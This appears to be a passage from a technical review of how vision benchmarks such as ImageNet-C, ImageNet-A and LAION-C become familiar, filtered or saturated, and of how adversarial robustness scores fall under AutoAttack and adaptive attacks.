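Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, and found no consistent drop in performance on the new corruptions. But the three models trained only on ImageNet had error rates 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, while the two that had learned from hundreds of millions of extra images had slightly higher ones. We would expect this if the extra images had made ImageNet-C a little familiar, but five models with different architectures are weak evidence.

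### How much of CLIP's success comes from familiar images

CLIP does very well on several ImageNet variants without training on ImageNet itself. It compares an image with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Open versions of CLIP learn from the public LAION dataset, so researchers can remove part of the training set, retrain the model and see how its performance changes.

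Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity to LAION's images, from 35% on sketches with nothing similar there to as much as 69% on those with a duplicate. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, since popular subjects may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

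So the team removed the LAION images most similar to the test images and retrained. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded the similarity, $s_t$. They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to $t$ was greater than $s_t$. After this, no remaining LAION image was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet.

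For ImageNet-Sketch, this rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

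A year later, several of the same researchers challenged that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The rule had deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but it left millions of sketches of other things, so the researchers set out to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest.

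Renditions made up between 7.9% and 13.9% of a deduplicated LAION, depending on how strict the classifier was, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. At least 6.4% of the pruned training set from 2023 was still renditions. The team trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks after removing images in the wrong style from them.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
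|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training set. The filter also removed many genuine photographs, but that can't explain the loss, because accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The ratio between the photograph-only model's accuracy and the random-sample model's stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger sets. They tested only one CLIP architecture.

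The two studies' results are consistent. To do well on test sketches, CLIP needs many drawings in its training data, but not near-copies of them. Its high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore poor evidence that it can handle a style it wasn't trained on.

On the photographic tests ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the CLIP trained only on photographs beat the accuracy expected from its clean score by about as much as other CLIP models did, so exposure to drawings doesn't explain that advantage. Exposure to odd viewpoints and cluttered scenes might explain it, but removing such photographs from the training set would require a definition of which ones count. The 2023 study had already raised this problem for ImageNet-A, whose images share no obvious style.

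### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make test images unfamiliar again, as they were in 2019, by using distortions so artificial that they would rarely appear even in a web crawl. They applied six distortions, each at five intensities, to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs (273 for each of 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "tool"), producing 131,040 test images. They evaluated 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that are now several generations old.

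The table lists the distortions. The "best model" is the highest scorer among the 16 classifiers with published results for every distortion. The last two columns come from a check described below.

| Distortion | What it does | Best human | Best model | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
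| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
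| Stickers | pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Distortions this severe might destroy the information needed to identify the object. To check, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a very large Vision Transformer pre-trained on about two billion LAION images, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so most of the images still contain enough information to classify them.

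The check has limits. On the most heavily stickered images, the fine-tuned model reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. The published figures are also inconsistent. An appendix that splits the results by intensity implies averages that rise with fine-tuning from about 45% to 61% for Stickers and from about 12% to 90% for Geometric Shapes.

The fine-tuning also shows directly how familiarity inflates a score. Li and colleagues added the distortions to the training set without changing the test images, and accuracy on one distortion rose by 42 points. The same could happen to LAION-C by accident, because its images are public. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on it.

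### Whether ImageNet-C has become familiar

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer OOD for web-trained models. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They also showed that many models' scores level off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C. Finally, they compared the datasets using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features in a neural network:

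$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The search is the most direct evidence, and it shows that web-trained models were probably trained on images with these corruptions, but not how much this exposure raises their scores.

The levelling-off is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, because a test can be hard for other reasons. A plain grey square is impossible to classify however many grey squares a model has seen. In LAION-C, shapes or stickers hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest intensity and more than 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues also chose the intensities so that, at the highest, people or a mid-sized Vision Transformer would have to guess. Blurring the pictures in ImageNet-C more would lower its scores too. Mintun and colleagues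 avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two benchmarks for an ordinary network before comparing other models.

FID compares whole collections, so it can miss a small number of corrupted images, and the mixture experiment suggests that a network can learn a corruption from only a few examples. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for instance, are established genres on the web. If they made up 0.1% of LAION-400M, that would be 400,000 images, but they would have almost no effect on the FID. FID also depends on subject matter, and LAION-C covers only 16 broad classes.

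Zero-shot CLIP doesn't do especially well on ImageNet-C, which raises further doubt about whether web images make blur and noise familiar. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on ImageNet-R, far above the 35.1% of a standard ResNet-50. But across synthetic shifts, including ImageNet-C, and adversarial attacks, CLIP models averaged 11.8% below the matching ImageNet models. Much of this gap comes from CLIP's lower clean accuracy. After allowing for that, Wang and colleagues found the two groups comparable, so there is still no sign that having seen corrupted images gave CLIP an advantage. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* reports a similar result for shot noise, under which CLIP kept 65% of its clean accuracy, slightly less than the ResNet-50's 70%.

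The evidence that familiarity explains scores is therefore much stronger for drawings than for blur and noise. The experiment that Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran for renditions has not been repeated for blur and noise, which would mean removing the blurred and noisy images from LAION, retraining, and testing on ImageNet-C.

LAION-C may still be useful for separating models, whatever makes it hard. Li and colleagues report that the scores of nine LAION-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other OOD benchmarks. That figure probably overstates the differences between models, because it seems to include the variation between easy and hard intensities. The overall LAION-C scores of the 16 individually listed classifiers, from old ResNets to the newest designs, have a standard deviation of only about 17 points.

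Comparing how the two benchmarks rank models is more informative. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66. This statistic is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.66 means that they put about one pair in six in opposite orders.

The individual scores also suggest that accuracy doesn't depend only on the size of the training set. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21K, with 14 million images, scored 47.1% on LAION-C. A ViT-B first trained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%, but it also split its input into larger patches, which may have lowered its accuracy.

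### Comparing models with people

Human results help show whether a model scores low because it is weak or because nobody could recognise the images. The main earlier source, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), reports 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as silhouettes, sketches and photographs with added noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then saw a pattern that interrupted further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The short display was meant to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass.

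Li and colleagues gave people much longer. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had another two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The 19 participants each classified 600 LAION-C images in a darkened cabin and were offered a small bonus for high accuracy. Practice rounds used different distortions so that participants wouldn't get used to those in the test.

The average person scored 47.0% and the best human result was 55.2%. Four of the 16 listed classifiers did better, led by EVA-G, a very large Transformer, at 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Because each participant saw only two distortions, the best human result combines the best result on each distortion, from a group of about six people.

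The models' lead comes almost entirely from Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions, the best human results average 64.0%, and EVA02-L, the best model there, averages 63.3%. Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on heavily covered pictures partly by using whatever background is still visible. For example, if there is water between the stickers, "boat" is a good guess even when the boat is hidden.

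People and models also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how accurate each is. If a person gets 50% right and a model 60%, chance agreement is 50%, so if they agree on 70% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.4. Most values on LAION-C were between about 0.15 and 0.45, much the same range as for older models, so higher accuracy hasn't made the models' mistakes more like people's.

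Li and colleagues describe the result as a "paradigm shift", from people outperforming models to models matching or outperforming the best people. The shift began earlier, since Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the best models beat people on most of their 17 image sets, and that a larger training set helped more than any change of architecture. LAION-C adds the finding that models keep their lead on distortions unlikely to be in their training data, and against people who had time to look. This is some evidence that training on more data improves generalisation as well as making test images more familiar.

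### Whether artificial distortions say anything about natural ones

If a distortion is almost absent from billions of web images, cameras will hardly ever produce it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their images are highly artificial, and present them as a stand-in for unforeseen problems.

Tests with artificial corruptions can indicate how models will handle real ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* found that methods that improved ImageNet-C scores also reduced errors on real blurry photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene. Their accuracy under simulated corruptions correlated very strongly with accuracy on real photographs taken in adverse conditions.

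These results support ImageNet-C more than LAION-C, because simulated blur looks like real blur. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from an artificial corruption to a real one when the two look alike, and probably doesn't otherwise. By that reasoning, a model's score on Vertical Lines is weak evidence of its accuracy in fog. Stickers and Geometric Shapes may be more relevant because real objects often block each other, though hundreds of small patches seldom cover a real object. LAION-C would be more convincing as a general test if its rankings predicted accuracy on new photographs better than ImageNet-C's do.

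### Continued use of the older tests

The older benchmarks remain standard in 2026, especially in work on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to unlabelled test images as they arrive. In *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) test their method on ImageNet-C at its highest corruption strength, and on ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The method raises the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 69.0%. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026) report a 9.8% improvement for CLIP on ImageNet variants that they call out-of-distribution.

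Familiarity with the test images matters less when researchers compare several adaptation methods on one model, as Zhang and colleagues do, because every method starts with the same exposure. It matters more when researchers say what the tests represent. Modi and colleagues describe OOD test domains as unseen, but CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images, which probably included drawings.

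## Test sets and scores built around older models

A test can also go out of date because its images or scoring depend on a particular model. Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 to choose the photographs in ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-C's usual score compares every network with AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Both networks are old, but they still affect newer models' scores.

### Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

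Hendrycks and colleagues wanted photographs that people recognise easily but classifiers get wrong. For the category "dragonfly", they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times. That left 1,452 dragonfly photographs, from which they picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished test set correctly.

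In ARES-Bench, the ordinary ResNet-50 has the lowest ImageNet-A score, 0.1%. VGG13, an older CNN, scores 2.2%, although it is six points less accurate on clean images. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained separately scored 2.17%, so Liu and colleagues probably tested the same trained copy that had been used to filter the test images. Even the 2.17% score is not very informative about the network, because AlexNet scored 1.77% with a clean accuracy nearly 20 points lower.

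Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 categories, and found a bend, or "knee", at about ResNet-50's level. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on the ordinary photographs came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

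A simple calculation shows how filtering can produce this shape. Suppose ResNet-50 correctly classifies a share $a_0$ of the candidate photographs. Suppose also that a better model gets all of those right plus some others, and that a worse model gets only some of them right. After the filter removes ResNet-50's successes, a model with accuracy $a$ on all the candidates scores

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0}\right)$$

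on the photographs that remain. If $a_0$ is 90%, a model that gets 89% of the candidates right scores zero, one that gets 91% right scores 10%, and one that gets 95% right scores 50%. Each point above ResNet-50's level is worth ten points on the filtered set. Real models' mistakes overlap less neatly, so weak models score slightly above zero, but 90% is a realistic figure. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers usually reach at least that on normal photographs from these categories.

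Filtering therefore selects photographs that are hard for any classifier along with those that ResNet-50 and similar networks happened to get wrong, without distinguishing the two. Newer models quickly learn to classify many of the second kind. ObjectNet, which wasn't filtered this way, shows the difference. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

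| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 75.9% | 86.6% | 10.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 17.9% | 30.6% | 12.7 points |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1% | 59.8% | 59.7 points |

ImageNet-A was much the harder of the two shifted test sets for ResNet-50, but for ConvNeXt-L it is much the easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the ImageNet-A photographs expose weaknesses that classifiers share, because they also fooled every other architecture the team tested. Even DeiT-base, a Transformer, scored only 28.2%. Training a ResNet-50 on 80% of the photographs didn't improve its accuracy on the rest, so they don't seem to share one easily learned pattern. These results support the test as a collection of real failures, and the best ARES-Bench score, 61.0%, is still well below the human estimate. But DeiT-base scored 13 times as high as the new ResNet-50, so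 the weaknesses are only partly shared. A large gain on ImageNet-A since 2019 is poor evidence of an equally large gain in robustness.

The filter may also have affected conclusions about training methods. Hendrycks and colleagues compared data augmentations on a ResNet-50, found that the best one raised its score to only 7.3%, and concluded that augmentation hardly helps. A ResNet-50 is the network most likely to repeat the filter's mistakes, so the same augmentations might help another architecture more.

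### SWAG and BERT

A filtered test for language models had already become easy soon after its release. *SWAG* (2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions, each describing a scene from a video and offering four possible continuations. One is the real next caption. A language model wrote the other three, and the designers kept wrong answers that a group of existing models couldn't easily detect. The best model at the time scored 59%, compared with 88% for people. About two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported a score of 86% for a Transformer pre-trained on books and Wikipedia.

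BERT had learned mostly to detect differences in style between human and machine writing, which the filter models had missed, rather than to predict what happens next. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed the scene descriptions, and BERT still scored 74.8% from the four continuations alone. When they also shuffled the words in each continuation, it scored 60.4%, more than the earlier best model had scored with the full question.

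Zellers and colleagues then built a new test, HellaSwag, using BERT as the filter and a better language model to write the wrong answers. BERT scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. They concluded that benchmarks have to change along with models. Newer models improved quickly on ImageNet-A, as they did on SWAG, but ImageNet-A has no machine-written answers that could reveal the correct choice, so the improvement doesn't imply that newer models rely on shortcuts.

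Filtering a test again with a newer model makes it harder, but not necessarily fairer. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when it shared its pre-trained base with the filter.

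Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. With strong filters, the MNLI scores all fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change a model's rank. The filters also disproportionately kept questions on which annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on doubtful labels. The model used for filtering doesn't always come last, either. BERT had the highest score on HellaSwag, although Zellers and colleagues had used it to select the incorrect answer options.

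*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) also points out that a filter can remove every example of a skill that the filtering model has already mastered, even if the task requires that skill. The same applies to images. If a new classifier failed on simple photographs that ResNet-50 gets right, its ImageNet-A score wouldn't show the failure.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

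ImageNet-C has an old model in its scoring rule instead of its images. As a formula, the mean corruption error of a network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{mCE}_f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

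Dividing by AlexNet's error also determines how much each corruption counts. If AlexNet gets 50% of images wrong under one corruption and 90% under another, cutting a new model's error by one percentage point improves its score 1.8 times as much under the first as under the second. A different reference model can therefore reverse the order of two networks whose scores are close, although Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do".

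One example uses published results for three corruptions to compare ResNet-18, a small ResNet, with a version of VGG-19, an older CNN with more layers than VGG13. Dividing each network's published score by ResNet-50's cancels AlexNet's errors and makes ResNet-50 the reference. Lower scores are better.

| Corruption | ResNet-18, AlexNet as reference | VGG-19, AlexNet as reference | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 as reference | VGG-19, ResNet-50 as reference |
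|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 69 | 61 | 121.1 | 107.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 90 | 94 | 105.9 | 110.6 |
| Pixelation | 80 | 85 | 103.9 | 110.4 |
| Average | 79.7 | 80.0 | 110.3 | 109.3 |

ResNet-18 is slightly ahead of VGG-19 when AlexNet is the reference, but behind it when ResNet-50 is the reference. ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet most under changed brightness, so using ResNet-50 as the reference gives more weight to brightness, where ResNet-18 does worse than VGG-19. The published scores are whole numbers, so rounding alone could explain ResNet-18's 0.3-point lead in the AlexNet columns.

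The same calculation over all 15 corruptions leaves the order of the seven original networks unchanged, so the choice of reference is a minor problem unless two models are nearly tied. Subtracting the error on clean images can matter more. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts a network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, then divides the result by the same difference for AlexNet. ResNet-50 has a much better ordinary score than AlexNet, but they found almost no progress between the two families of network on the relative score.

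A simple average of the error rates needs no reference model. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports this average alongside the mean corruption error. It also notes that researchers had prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it has to specify whose AlexNet figures it used.

Liu and colleagues kept AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference for ImageNet-C in ARES-Bench. They subtract the mean corruption error from 100 so that higher is better. ResNet-50 scores 23.3, but this is not the percentage of corrupted images it classified correctly. On this scale AlexNet would score zero and SqueezeNet −4.4, although both classify some of the images correctly. The ARES-Bench average for natural robustness combines this AlexNet-relative score with accuracies on nine other image sets.

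### Measuring saturation

A benchmark can saturate even if its images are sound and its scoring rule is sensible. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but could still improve a lot, they call the benchmark stagnated.

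They measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, both written as fractions. The first step is to estimate how much the difference between the two could vary by chance on a test with $n$ questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}\qquad\text{with }\alpha=0.5$$

The index is then

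$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The saturation score is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

The usual formula for a standard error has $\alpha=1$. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions, for example, the index is 0.82 with $\alpha=0.5$, which counts as high saturation, but nearly zero with $\alpha=1$.

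The index can also be calculated for image classifiers. The table does this for three tests in ARES-Bench, using the published scores and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Test | Images | Best score | Fifth-best score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 50,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 0.81 |
| AutoAttack at 4/255 | 1,000 | 62.3% | 55.6% | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 61.0% | 51.8% | 0.22 |

With $\alpha=1$, all three values fall to almost zero. The AutoAttack result also shows that the index doesn't measure whether models are near a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so a test on which the best model fails more than a third of the time can count as highly saturated, even though it would be stagnated at most by their own definition.

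ImageNet-A has the lowest saturation index of the three, partly because filtering widens the differences between models that outperform ResNet-50. A low index therefore shows that a test separates the best models, but not that it measures the right thing.

### What makes benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but that count depends on their settings. When they changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a looser test, comparing the best model with the median of 53 models, and excluded only four of 56 benchmarks because the gap was too small. The median model is usually much weaker than the fifth best, so a benchmark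 can pass this test and still fail to distinguish the top models.

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included other benchmark features. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but that trend wasn't statistically significant on its own. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, but their data can't establish the cause.

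Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly true by construction, since a larger number of questions, $n$, lowers the index for any given gap. Using more questions is still useful because it makes small differences easier to detect.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. But the sample included only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

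All of these findings come from language models, and Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left out benchmarks with images. The finding about test set size is the safest to apply to vision, because sampling error works the same way for photographs as for questions. Size matters especially for adversarial tests, which often use few images. An effect of benchmark age is plausible for vision too. Li and colleagues' evidence that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off is consistent with such an effect, but they studied one old benchmark rather than benchmarks of different ages.

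The finding about private test sets is harder to apply to these benchmarks. Keeping a test set private can stop developers from training on its exact images, but it wouldn't have kept other blurred photographs or sketches out of web-scale training sets. ImageNet-A would also have the same knee if its photographs had stayed private.

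## Attacks and leaderboard rules that stand still

In an adversarial test, the attack computes new altered images for every model, so there is no fixed set to keep private. The attack can still go out of date. When researchers devise a better one, an unchanged model's robust accuracy can fall years after publication.

### Why published scores tend to fall

A published robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because an attack that fails may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. The true value is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, and computing it is impractical. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

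For some images, mathematical methods can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound:

$$A_{\text{proved}}\ \le\ A_{\text{true}}\ \le\ A_{\text{attack}}$$

On RobustBench, the lower and upper bounds nearly meet for one small CIFAR-10 network that was trained to make proofs easy. Proofs cover 32.24% of the test images, and the network scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks not trained this way, the lower bound is often far too low to be useful, so their published scores are only upper bounds.

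### AutoAttack

Researchers who proposed a defence used to choose and tune the attacks that tested it. A badly tuned attack made the defence look stronger than it was, and readers had no easy way to tell. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that everyone could run the same test with nothing to tune.

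They found two weaknesses in projected gradient descent, the usual attack. It moves by a fixed step size, and the best size varies from model to model. It also usually relies on the cross-entropy loss, which can leave the attack with no direction to follow. Suppose a network gives category $i$ the score $z_i$, which it converts into a probability $p_i$. The gradient of the loss for the correct category $y$ is

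$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is tiny and the computer may round the gradient to zero. A developer can cause this by accident. If the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, the network is about 87% confident. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but its confidence then rounds to 100% and the attack stalls.

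Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one gap between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −0.5 before and after the multiplication. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy had 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of their attack, but only 41.2% under the DLR version.

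AutoAttack has four components:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best image found so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a version of the DLR loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong categories with the highest scores.
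- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the most damaging one within the budget.
- Square Attack makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four of its attacks. This matters because each attack fails badly on some models. At worst, APGD-CE gave a model a score 89 points higher than the best attack did, and even APGD-DLR, the most reliable of the four, sometimes gave scores more than ten points too high. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

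### How far early scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. For 48 of them, the score was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. The table shows six CIFAR-10 defences that are still listed on RobustBench, with a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
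|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |

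AutoAttack lowered some scores much more than others, which changed the ranking. Standard adversarial training lost three points and overtook defences that had seemed much better. Among the 25 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at exactly 8/255, the two with the highest reported scores came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack.

### Attacks tailored to one defence

Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, even though nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. The researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general, but it shows that peer review and developers' own testing had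 not been enough to rule out successful attacks.

One of the 13 was k-winners-take-all. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output jumps about and the gradient is valid only in a minute region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly perturbed copies of the image:

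$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise. With an attack that follows this average, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse, probably because the attack used in training couldn't find good adversarial examples either.

Another defence was designed to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each image and rejecting those whose scores changed too much. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ordinary attacks produce images that are either classified with unusually high confidence or unusually close to the boundary between two categories. They instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a normal picture from another category. The detector caught only 17% of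 these images, and none when the attack also accounted for the noise.

AutoAttack wouldn't have found this weakness, because its components are designed to change the classifier's answer and don't account for a separate detector. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A standard test is still useful, but it can therefore be trusted only for some kinds of defence.

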